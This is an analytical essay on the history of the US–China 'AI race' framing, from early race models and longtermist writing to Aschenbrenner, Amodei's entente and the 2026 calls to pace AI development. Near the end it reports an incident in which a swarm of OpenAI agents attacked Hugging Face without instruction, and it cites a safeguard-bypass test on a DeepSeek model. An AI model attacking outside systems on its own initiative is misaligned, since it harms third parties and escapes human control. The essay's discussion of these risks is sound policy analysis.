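| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

With an enmity of 0.75, a country gains by speeding up alone, but if both countries speed up, each does worse than if both had gone slowly. A government that accepts an argument for hurrying can therefore end up worse off once the other government accepts it too.

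The threshold also depends heavily on how much haste raises the risk of disaster. If going fast raised the risk to 50 percent, it would not be worthwhile at any enmity below 1. If it raised the risk only to 15 percent, it would be worthwhile once enmity passed about 0.14. Two people who agree completely about the Chinese government can still disagree about racing because they disagree about the safety of AI.

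Another result in the paper gave safety strategists a reason, unrelated to democracy, to want a large lead. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.5 therefore produces half of full safety when enmity is 1, and full safety when enmity is 0.5. In the model, a team that is far enough ahead can be careful without losing the race, and this applies equally to Chinese and American teams.

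The model is too simple to settle what any government should do. Every team has the same enmity towards every other team, so the model cannot represent a democracy that fears an autocracy more than the autocracy fears it. The researchers noted that others could relax this assumption. They also set the value of a team's own success at 1 in every case, though an American citizen might value an American company's success much less if the company used its power badly.

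### An older fear of lasting tyranny

People who studied catastrophic risks worried about permanent dictatorship long before the Trump administration adopted great-power competition as its doctrine. In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom co-edited, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) considered whether a totalitarian government could take over the world and last. On the economics blog Econlib (2008), Caplan quoted his estimate of a 5 percent chance that such a government would emerge within a thousand years and survive at least another thousand. He acknowledged that the figure involved guesswork.

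He took some comfort from history. In highlights from a draft, posted on Econlib (2005), he observed that the main totalitarian regimes had not lasted very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and its Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. Since the worst repression in both countries eased after a leader died, a great deal depends on whether new technology could sustain such repression after a leader's death.

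Caplan warned that people who wanted a world government to manage catastrophic risks might be preparing the way for totalitarianism, which he thought the greater threat. The same warning applies to an AI project powerful enough to rule the world, even one based in a democracy, because no other countries would be left to resist it if it turned bad. His fear therefore does not directly support the policy claim.

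Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, brought the subject to a wider audience in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which would include an unbreakable world dictatorship even if nobody died. Ord thought AI that escaped human control was the larger danger, and put the chance of it causing an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in ten. 80,000 Hours, a group that advises people on how to do good with their careers, cites both Caplan and Ord in its guide *Risks of stable totalitarianism*.

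For researchers who cared about the very long term, whether a rival state was an enemy depended mostly on how long its tyranny would last. The political scientist Allan Dafoe once gave what he called a conservative estimate that extinction would prevent 10,000 trillion lives, assuming a billion people at a time living on Earth for a billion years. On that scale, fifty years of dictatorship would be terrible but brief, while a permanent dictatorship would spoil nearly all of the future. These researchers therefore had to show that an autocracy's lead could become permanent, which is a stronger claim than American officials needed. The evidence from Xinjiang is strong evidence of how Beijing behaves, but it cannot show that a Chinese lead could be permanent.

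### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter discussed racing without mentioning countries. The company said it was worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI expected that it would typically do this when the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. It also promised to avoid uses of AI that would "unduly concentrate power", without specifying in whose hands.

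This was in effect a promise not to treat a careful rival as an enemy. As written, it applied to a Chinese laboratory as much as to a Californian one. But OpenAI did not define "value-aligned" and could have decided that no project under an authoritarian government qualified. The promise was also easy to make in 2018, when nobody was close to building AGI. In April 2026, Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's new principles no longer included the promise. In a blog post that month, Sam Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" and said the only solution was to share the technology widely so that nobody had the ring.

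### Dafoe's research agenda

Dafoe did more than anyone to connect the abstract idea of an AI race to international politics. In a 2017 talk to effective altruists, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, he quoted the head of DeepMind warning that a race would lead developers to cut corners on safety. He added that the race was between countries as well as between American companies. He thought the world might be entering an age of "AI nationalism", in which governments built up their own champions, and said China was already doing so. He rejected halting AI altogether, partly because of its benefits and partly because he thought a halt was politically impossible.

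His research agenda, Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, names four sources of catastrophe:

- totalitarian rule made robust by lie detectors, autonomous weapons and constant surveillance;
- war between great powers, whether deliberate or accidental;
- superhuman AI that is not fully aligned with human values;
- competition so intense that people give up what they value to keep power and wealth.

Tyranny comes first on the list, and Dafoe's concern about it extended beyond China. He feared that AI would make democracies themselves vulnerable to "totalitarian backsliding". Dictators have usually needed soldiers and police willing to carry out repression, and autonomous weapons could free them from that need. This is one way a modern tyranny might outlast those Caplan described. Dafoe also thought AI could help democracy, for example by advising citizens, making officials more accountable or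 searching data for crimes without exposing everyone's private information.

Dafoe thought some of this could happen soon. Wiblin and Harris (2018) introduced an interview with him, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, by saying that he expected trouble for global politics even if AI stopped improving, as long as people kept collecting data and building sensors.

Dafoe cited the 2013 race model and extended its questions to states. He thought it plausible that a race is more dangerous when the leader is only slightly ahead, in which case it would arguably be better for the leaders to stop their capabilities from spreading. This was a safety argument for something like export controls, and he made it four years before the chip controls, without reference to China's political system. But he asked whether the conclusion was robust, and pointed to an economic model in which competition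 is fiercest when the racers are far apart.

He gave as much attention to ending a race as to winning one. He compared several kinds of international body, from an agency that sets safety standards to one that would itself control the most dangerous AI, like the authority the United States proposed for atomic energy in 1946. He thought agreement would be hard because governments could not easily agree on what compliance meant or verify it. But in 2018 he judged that China and the West were more cooperative than the rivals in other arms races, a view that soon looked dated. He also called it foolish to "squabble over relative gains" if doing so made safe development less likely, which comes close to rejecting the rivalry claim.

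### A new think tank and its alumni in government

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the work on risks from advanced AI, brought these concerns into Washington by paying for CSET, the Georgetown University think tank that later counted race language in the news. Muehlhauser (2019) announced the funding that February in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. The foundation gave $55 million over five years, and two more grants in 2021 brought the total to about $102 million.

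Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) does not list winning a race among the reasons for the first grant to the center (CSET). The foundation thought national security officials were often too focused on technological superiority. It agreed with Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, that superiority is not the same as security, because it does nothing to prevent accidents or what Danzig called emergent effects, which are dangers that arise from a whole system rather than any one part. For example, two armies may each feel they must strike first or lose their weapons. The foundation wrote that "the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority" could make such risks much worse. It also worried that CSET might draw so much attention to AI that governments regulated it too early.

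Jason Matheny led the new centre, CSET, while serving on the National Security Commission on AI. Ben Buchanan, who studied cybersecurity and statecraft, was one of its first fellows. Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on national security under Obama, also joined. All three went to work at the White House in 2021. Transformer cites reporting by *Wired* that traced the key work on the 2022 chip controls to people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. Matheny left in 2022 to run RAND, a policy research organisation, and Chhabra later joined Anthropic.

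In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan recalled that a small group, including Chhabra, arrived at the White House in 2021 convinced that computing power was the key to progress in AI. They based this on a 2020 paper showing that AI systems improved predictably with more computing power, and on GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released that year. Few others in the White House were thinking about AI, he said, because they were dealing with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine, but Jake Sullivan gave the group "a lot of rope". Buchanan wanted the most aggressive controls possible but accepted that Sullivan had to balance other concerns.

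Several of the people who wrote the policy of keeping the largest possible lead thus came from the think tank that a foundation had funded partly to moderate the pursuit of superiority. This need not be a contradiction, because a lead can give time for safety work. In the 2013 model, the leading team automatically turns its lead into precautions, though a government has to choose to do so. Buchanan said that the best defence of the policy was that it "buys us time", and that the United States would get "zero points" if it did not use that time. But he mostly wanted to use it to speed up the adoption of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

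Critics thought the philosophy had shaped policy more directly. Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) accused longtermists, who give great moral weight to future generations, of quietly pressing the White House to be more aggressive towards China. It said they feared what authoritarian regimes would do with advanced AI. The careers of Matheny and Buchanan, and the foundation's money, are good evidence that people from this community influenced the controls, but weaker evidence of their motives. Buchanan said the controls made sense without any assumption about AGI, because China could use the same chips to design nuclear weapons and break codes. As an official defending a controversial policy, he had reason to emphasise its conventional benefits, but those benefits were real, and Chhabra's background was in national security, where they would have been reason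 enough to support the controls.

### *The New Fire*

Buchanan also wrote a book about democracy and AI, *The New Fire*, published in March 2022, with Andrew Imbrie, a CSET colleague who had co-written one of the studies of race language. According to The Cipher Brief's review, the book returns throughout to whether autocracies can harness AI better than democracies and whether China has an advantage over the West. Buchanan and Imbrie describe three groups with different views of AI. Evangelists expect it to do great good if people manage it well. Warriors believe that a country must use it for national security. Cassandras, named after the prophetess in Greek myth, predict disaster.

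Buchanan and Imbrie argued that AI need not favour tyrants. According to a summary quoted by Democracy Digest, they held that democracies could use AI in ways that strengthened their own values and put autocracies "on the defensive". They were replying to Yuval Noah Harari and others, who thought machine learning rewards whoever gathers the most data in one place. Buchanan had already attacked that view in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020, urging Americans to focus on computing power instead of data. If computing power matters more, access to everyone's records helps a dictator less, and the advantage shifts towards the democracies that make the best chips and chip-making machines.

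The argument is a good answer to the fear that democracies are bound to lose, and developments in AI since 2020 have supported Buchanan's emphasis on computing power. It gives less reason to think that a democracy will use AI well once it leads. The claim that democracies can combine AI with their values is only about what is possible. Whether they do so depends on laws and oversight, which computing power does not supply. Buchanan and Imbrie also combined concerns that the 2013 model had treated separately. A reader could come away wanting both democratic victory and safe AI, without learning how much of one to give up for the other.

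### Karnofsky's two frames

Holden Karnofsky (2021), a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, addressed that trade-off directly in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, a September post on his blog Cold Takes. He supposed that AI would soon automate most scientific and technological progress, and contrasted two ways of thinking about it. In the "competition" frame, the main concern is who develops such AI first, including whether the leading governments are authoritarian, while in the "caution" frame it is that nobody rushes. The competition frame is close to the view that dominated Washington, except that Karnofsky applied it to companies and individuals as well as countries.

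Karnofsky ranked the possible outcomes under the caution frame. The worst was AI that pursued its own goals. The second worst was a world in which rival countries or coalitions with extremely advanced technology raced to expand or fought one another, perhaps leaving one regime in permanent control of a large part of the galaxy. Negotiated rules would be better. The best outcome would be enough coordination for humanity to delay any irreversible step and think about what it wanted. Like Caplan and Ord, Karnofsky feared permanent tyranny, but he thought a hostile race could produce it.

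People who use the two frames often want opposite things. Those focused on competition may want to speed up AI in less authoritarian countries and take a hard line abroad, while those focused on caution may want to slow investment and improve relations between the great powers. Karnofsky acknowledged that the frames could overlap, since a cautious person might favour moving fast now so that one country gains a big enough lead to slow down later.

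Karnofsky took both frames seriously but feared that people would overrate competition. He wrote that helping the good side beat the bad side is more exciting than avoiding an accident, that speeding up a laboratory can also make money, and that people tend to be too confident about which side is good. When he asked which governments were least likely to use advanced technology to entrench one group's power, he could not name any he felt "great about". His foundation had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, so funders like him faced the temptation he described.

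Karnofsky thought the choice between going slowly and going fast depended above all on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In the invented numbers for the two options, the case for speed disappears as haste becomes more dangerous. Specialists disagreed about how hard safety would be. Karnofsky cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, in which some put the chance that AI would drastically damage humanity's future below 5 percent and others put it above 95. Dafoe had found a similar spread in 2018, when some people expected safety to add 1 to 10 percent to the cost of a system and others expected it to more than double the cost.

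Jeffrey Ding questioned whether the model should treat countries as the teams. In a talk to effective altruists, he traced the language of an AI arms race and a technological cold war to "techno-nationalism", the assumption that the nation-state is the main unit for understanding technology. He wanted to revive the older idea that technology advances across borders, while taking politics seriously. His 2018 study had already shown how closely the American and Chinese AI industries were connected, which makes it hard to sort their people into national teams. His objection became weaker as export controls and visa rules separated the two industries, but it still partly holds, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have been racing one another even if China had had no AI industry.

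## The framing in AI safety strategy since 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. A common reply was that China would use the time to catch up. Safety strategists, who had mostly discussed that problem among themselves, now had to answer it in public. Several who took the danger of losing control of AI very seriously still decided that a democracy had to build it first.

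### *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on controlling superhuman AI until the company dismissed him in April 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay on where AI was heading. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, the essay argued that trends in computing power, spending and algorithms implied AGI by about 2027. AGI would then speed up AI research so much that vastly superhuman AI would follow about a year later. Whoever had that AI would race ahead in every science and technology and so gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

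Aschenbrenner made the strongest version of the claim that leadership in AI brings power. The National Security Commission on AI had written in 2021 that advances in AI build on themselves, and he added a mechanism and a date. His main analogy was the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with far better technology destroyed much of Iraq's army and lost only a few hundred soldiers. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. The war shows what a technological gap can do once the weapons exist, but the United States needed decades and a huge industry to build those weapons, and Aschenbrenner had to assume that superintelligence would cut this to a few years.

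Aschenbrenner's version of the regime claim was also new among the texts that Washington read. He shared Allan Dafoe's fear that AI would free dictators from depending on willing soldiers and police, but he turned it into a near-term warning about a particular government. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) quotes an interview in which he said the stakes included "whether liberal democracy survives, whether the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] survives".

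Aschenbrenner admitted that he did not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions and pointed to its record, including the deaths under Mao, the camps in Xinjiang and the suppression of Hong Kong's freedoms. That record is a good reason not to trust the Party with superintelligence, but it is not a reason to trust the US government, which he expected to take over the work in a project like the Manhattan Project.

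*Situational Awareness* supports the policy claim with two arguments that earlier officials had not emphasized. The first is that being ahead is worth very little if American laboratories are handing their secrets to China "on a silver platter", as the chapter summaries say they are. The second is that a two-year lead would give a country time to stop and fix a dangerous system, which a two-month lead would not. It also proposes that the United States, once it is clearly winning, offer China a share of the peaceful benefits in return for giving up the race.

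*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on a forum for effective altruists, objects that Aschenbrenner's essay helps create the dangerous world it describes. It draws on the work of political scientist Nathan Sears, who argued that governments failed to deal with threats to humanity in the twentieth century because they kept treating them as threats to the nation. The objection is a fair criticism of the essay's tone, but it does not refute the essay's factual claims, such as the claim that the laboratories' security was poor.

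Events since 2024 have given more support to Aschenbrenner's claim that AI would accelerate its own development than to his claim that the resulting lead could bring military supremacy. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Nobody has yet turned such a lead into military supremacy.

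### The entente plan

Amodei had published a plan of his own in October 2024. Most of Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, concerns the good that AI could do in medicine, science and the economy. In a passage on peace and democracy he proposed an "entente", a word for a loose alliance. Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, quotes it at length, and the plan has four steps:

1. A coalition of democracies gains a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one. It secures its supply chain, scales up quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment.
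2. The coalition uses AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei called the stick.
3. It offers the benefits of AI to more and more countries if they support its strategy to promote democracy. This is the carrot, and he compared it to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.
4. The coalition grows until its worst adversaries are isolated and do better by accepting the same bargain, which means they stop competing with the democracies.

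The result could be an "eternal 1991", he wrote, referring to the year the Soviet Union broke up.

All four claims are here, and the first step could almost describe the Biden administration's chip policy. Amodei added an account of how the contest might end. Jake Sullivan had wanted the largest possible lead without saying what it would eventually be for, whereas Amodei wanted to trade it for a settlement. Amodei also saw no strong reason to expect AI to help democracy by itself. He thought propaganda and surveillance might well favour autocrats, so people would have to fight for the better outcome.

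The last step is the weakest because the rulers of the isolated autocracies must accept the bargain, and a coalition that exists to promote democracy is offering them prosperity for their countries but the probable loss of their own power. An early and mostly friendly commentary was titled *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*. A reader in Beijing could also conclude that this is the aim and decide to fight for parity whatever the consequences. Atoms for Peace is also a mixed precedent, since India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used American heavy water.

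Amodei took the name "entente" from a forthcoming RAND document, which he said laid out roughly the same strategy. Jason Matheny, CSET's first head, was running RAND by then. But RAND publishes researchers who disagree, and not all of its work on AGI supports an entente. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, by making its AI systems more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. They say explicitly that this is not a strategy for winning the race or slowing it down.

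### "Democratic AI" and mutual sabotage

OpenAI's Sam Altman made the simplest version of the case in July 2024, when he wrote in the *Washington Post* that the world had to choose between a democratic and an authoritarian vision of AI and that there was no third option. In March 2025 OpenAI used the same contrast to support its requests to the White House, which was gathering advice for an AI plan. The company asked for relief from state laws on AI, more power stations and data centres, faster adoption of AI by government, and export rules that would favour countries willing to build on "democratic AI". It also wanted the law to let developers train models on copyrighted work, arguing that if Chinese developers could use such data freely and Americans could not, "the race for AI is effectively over".

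OpenAI's argument for its copyright request depends only on a rival having looser rules, whether or not that rival is an autocracy. Japan, a democracy, already allowed a good deal of training on copyrighted material, so American companies would face the same disadvantage against a Japanese competitor. OpenAI added almost nothing to the framing in 2025 except the label "democratic AI", which it applied to the products of American companies, including its own.

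*Superintelligence Strategy*, published the same month, took a different position. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, and Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the National Security Commission on AI. They accepted the power claim in much the form Aschenbrenner gave it, but concluded that a bid for sole control of superintelligence would be reckless because rivals would act against it.

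The central idea of Hendrycks and his co-authors is "mutual assured AI malfunction", an analogue of nuclear deterrence. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) describe it as a situation in which rivals would answer any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The rivals might use cyberattacks or, at the extreme, bomb data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted governments to make this deterrence stable, keep chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, and compete by more ordinary means, such as making AI chips at home and adopting AI weapons carefully.

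Under the strategy's logic, an American project to dominate the world with AI would give China grounds to sabotage it, just as a Chinese project would give the United States grounds, regardless of which country is a democracy. The strategy therefore keeps the claims about power and rivalry, largely drops the claim about regime type, and replaces the goal of staying ahead with something closer to staying competitive and letting nobody get too far ahead. It is closer than any other American text discussed here to Putin's remark that no one should have a monopoly.

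Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can tell when a missile has hit a city. It is much harder to tell how close a laboratory is to superintelligence, and a government that guesses wrong could start a war over an ordinary training run or miss one that leads to superintelligence. Sabotage also only delays a project. Still, deterrence by sabotage is one answer to the question of what a nuclear-armed China would do while it was losing the AI race, which Aschenbrenner and Amodei both left open.

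### What the later texts inherited

The evidence that these writers inherited the framing from the official documents of 2017 to 2022 is strong in some places and missing in others.

The clearest link to the earlier period is the people involved in both. Schmidt helped write the commission's report and *Superintelligence Strategy*. Two others from that period also moved into related work, Matheny at RAND and Tarun Chhabra at Anthropic. Funding is another link. Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz's fortune supplied most of Open Philanthropy's grants, including those that founded CSET.

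Some of the arguments recur too. Amodei wrote in 2024 that American policymakers had once expected free trade to liberalise China and that this had not happened, an argument also made in the 2017 security strategy. In 2026 Anthropic warned against calling the competition a race, because a race has a finishing line. The commission had made the same point using the race to the moon. But a writer could make either point without having read a government report. The only source Amodei credited for the entente was RAND, and Aschenbrenner's favourite historical models were the Manhattan Project and the Gulf War.

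The parts that matter most to safety strategists came from elsewhere. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made "decisive strategic advantage" a standard term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The engineer Eric Drexler had made a very similar argument about nanotechnology in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He expected the technology to concentrate enormous power in what he called the leading force, and he hoped cooperating democracies would hold that power. Futurists were therefore discussing the idea that democracies should get to a world-changing technology first three decades before the Pentagon worried about Chinese AI.

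AI safety strategists inherited the policy tools of the earlier debate more than the reasons for them. By 2024 the export controls, the allied chip supply chain and the language about rules and norms were in place, and the strategists linked them to fears they already had. Influence also went the other way, since people from the AI safety community had helped write the controls. The new elements were the claim that a rival's victory could be permanent, the idea of using a lead to gain time for safety, and the offer of terms to the loser.

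### From democracy to dominance

As AI laboratories began to talk about democracy, the White House talked about it less. Three days after returning to office in January 2025, Donald Trump signed an order making it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, said that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. That argument is about power and rivalry, and it does not depend on the winner's form of government.

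The 2025 plan kept some of the older language. It told officials to counter authoritarian influence in international bodies and to check whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's positions. Michael Kratsios, back in the White House as Trump's science adviser, was one of its three signatories. In 2019 and 2020 he had explained "American values" in AI as privacy, civil liberties and fairness. The plan's account of those values emphasized free speech more, and it called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk.

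The administration's choice of customers shows the difference more plainly. In May 2025 it announced large AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both absolute monarchies. In December it said it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, far more powerful than any the Biden rules had allowed, to approved buyers in China, with the government taking a quarter of the proceeds. That sale is very hard to defend for anyone who accepts the regime claim, though someone who wants dominance can argue that Chinese companies should depend on American hardware. The National Security Strategy published that month said the United States would seek good relations with other nations without pressing democracy on them.

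### Three objections and their replies

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, answered Amodei within weeks. He called the entente a "suicide race" because both sides would lose massively if either won, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. His reason was that humanity was closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He argued that if the West scaled up quickly, China would do the same and both would cut corners. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI, and argued that a company with a secret plan would have every reason to share it, since losing to a competitor's controlled AI is better than losing to an uncontrolled one.

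The dispute between Amodei and Tegmark depends on how likely loss of control is. Amodei did not dismiss the danger. According to *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, in 2023 he put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 10 to 25 percent. One reader of Tegmark replied that the disagreement was over whether that danger was greater than the danger of endless authoritarian rule, and guessed that Amodei put the second at 50 to 75 percent if nobody acted. Amodei need not share that estimate, but comparing the two dangers is the right approach. In the terms of the 2013 race model, Amodei and Tegmark disagree about the risk of haste and possibly about enmity, and evidence about Xinjiang can only help with the question of enmity.

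Tegmark proposed an alternative he called the tool AI strategy. Each country would set binding safety standards for AI, as it does for drugs and aircraft, out of self-interest. AI that people can control would pass, but AGI would have to wait until its makers could give a numerical guarantee of safety. Once the United States and China had both set such standards, they could harmonise them and press other countries to follow. The comparison with drugs helps only up to a point, because a country that approves drugs slowly does not fear that a neighbour's faster approvals will let it conquer the world, and that fear drives the entente. Another reader similarly objected that the winning move was agreement rather than refusing to play, and that treaties on nuclear weapons and climate had gone badly.

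In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh challenged a different premise, that the United States and China were racing to superintelligence. He argued that little in the Chinese government's actions supported this belief, and that Americans who acted on it could start a real race. The Chinese policy documents described earlier support his first point, since they emphasize spreading AI through the economy. The best reply is that companies can race without the state's permission. The founder of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model alarmed Washington in January 2025, has said that its goal is AGI. By 2026, Chinese competition at the frontier was hard to call fictional, though a state-directed race to superintelligence might still be.

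The third objection came from inside the national security establishment. Colin Kahl, who headed Pentagon policy under Joe Biden, argued in the January 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Myth of the AI Race* that neither the United States nor China could achieve true dominance. That September, Bauschard (2026) raised a similar worry in *The Race to What?*, asking what a country is supposed to lead in. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Even with a better model, a country still has to mine the minerals, build the factories and train the soldiers to field drones.

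Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to overwhelm other factors such as industry, alliances and geography. Bauschard argued that if AI became that powerful, it was not obvious that the United States would still control it. A strategist who assumes that AI would be almost unlimited in power if China had it, but obedient if America had it, must explain what would make it obedient. Bauschard also cited a warning that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were nearing AGI might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable. Hendrycks and his co-authors tried to manage this danger through deterrence.

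### Anthropic's case in 2026

The fullest recent statement of the framing came from Anthropic. In January, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough to use it. He ranked the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize power, and also named democracies and AI companies as possible threats.

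In May 2026 Anthropic published *2028*, which makes all four claims: AI will soon alter the balance of power, China is the only country besides the United States with laboratories near the frontier, the political systems that produce the best AI will shape its rules, and democracies must therefore lead. Anthropic wanted democracies to be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and proposed to achieve this through tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a better one.

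Anthropic's evidence for the regime claim was mostly familiar. It wrote that repression has always needed human enforcers and that powerful AI might remove that need. It cited Xinjiang, where it said technology had already enabled repression on a scale that people alone could not achieve. But the system in Xinjiang also needed a huge number of officials, so it is at least as good an example of repression depending on people as of technology ending that dependence. Anthropic added that Chinese exports had helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. Research supports a link but has not settled whether the exports were the cause.

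The argument about safety was stronger and depended less on political systems. Anthropic reported that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test using a common method of bypassing safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These findings could worry someone with no opinion about the Communist Party, but they describe company practice, which Beijing could change by regulation, and a lead for democracies is only one possible response.

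Anthropic also repeated the old argument that a close race makes all the competitors careless. It concluded that safety talks with China would go best when the United States was far ahead. Anthropic's models compete with Chinese ones, so the policies it wants would help its business, although Nvidia's opposite advice would equally help Nvidia's business.

### Pacing, and the size of the lead

Two months later, employees of the same laboratories made a request that is hard to reconcile with racing. *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary, and called for an international effort. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed. The programmer Willison (2026) later counted 1,324 names, including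 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI endorsed the letter, saying that "the world" might need to pace AI's progress, in a statement that did not mention China or democracy (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Sixteen months earlier, the company had referred to China in every proposal it sent the White House.

The framing was still in use that summer. In a statement on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, Amodei warned of authoritarian governments building models more powerful than American ones.

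Amodei then tried to combine the two positions. In September he wrote that laboratories had to slow down. He was worried by the speed of progress and by a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. His plan had three steps: companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

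The order resembles the entente's, with democracies first and everyone else afterwards, but the democracies now come together to slow down. In a passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". By Bauschard's account, Amodei thought democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead. The size of the American lead, which earlier writers could leave vague, therefore limits how careful anyone can be.

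Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) both estimate the gap between open-weight and closed models. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and the best closed ones are American. Raschka counted the days each open model took to reach a score that a closed model had already achieved.

| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese, open) behind the closed frontier, December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
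| Amazon Ergo (American, open) behind the closed frontier, December 2026 (Raschka) | 177 days |
| Open models behind closed ones in the length of task they can do, September 2026 (Mozilla) | about 4.4 months |
| Lead that democracies should have by 2028 (Anthropic) | 12–24 months |

The best available figure for the American lead is thus about three months. American companies keep stronger models unreleased, which would make the true gap larger. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories have also begun to keep their best models private, which would make it smaller. Test scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run, where the American advantage is much greater. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027.

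The direction of change is also disputed. Mozilla found that the length of task open models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months. There is reason to doubt this projection, since the trend rests on few releases and Mozilla champions open software. Anthropic, which does not champion open software, expected the chip shortage to hold Chinese laboratories back.

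A three-month lead leaves little time for caution. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), published in November, he suggested that a company might wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help to build the next one. One such wait would use up most of a 93-day lead, and a second would exhaust it, unless Chinese laboratories also slowed down. This calculation is rough, because laboratories would keep working while they waited, but it suggests that the plan depends on either making the lead much longer or getting China to agree to slow down.

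Amodei still rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he asked the United States to pursue safety talks with China while "holding the line on export controls". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei backed three bills to tighten the controls and argued that the United States was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic for racing, agreed with him on that.

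Amodei had insisted that "legitimate democratic processes" must govern AI. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) objected that nobody had voted for the attempt to build machines that could replace people, and that voters would refuse if asked. He offered no proof of what voters would do. But a lead in AI, however large, can't answer his objection, because the case for democratic leadership depends on voters and courts having some control over how a democracy uses AI. So far companies have made most of the important decisions. The legislation Amodei outlined in November, with required risk assessments, outside audits and speed limits, would give elected governments more control.

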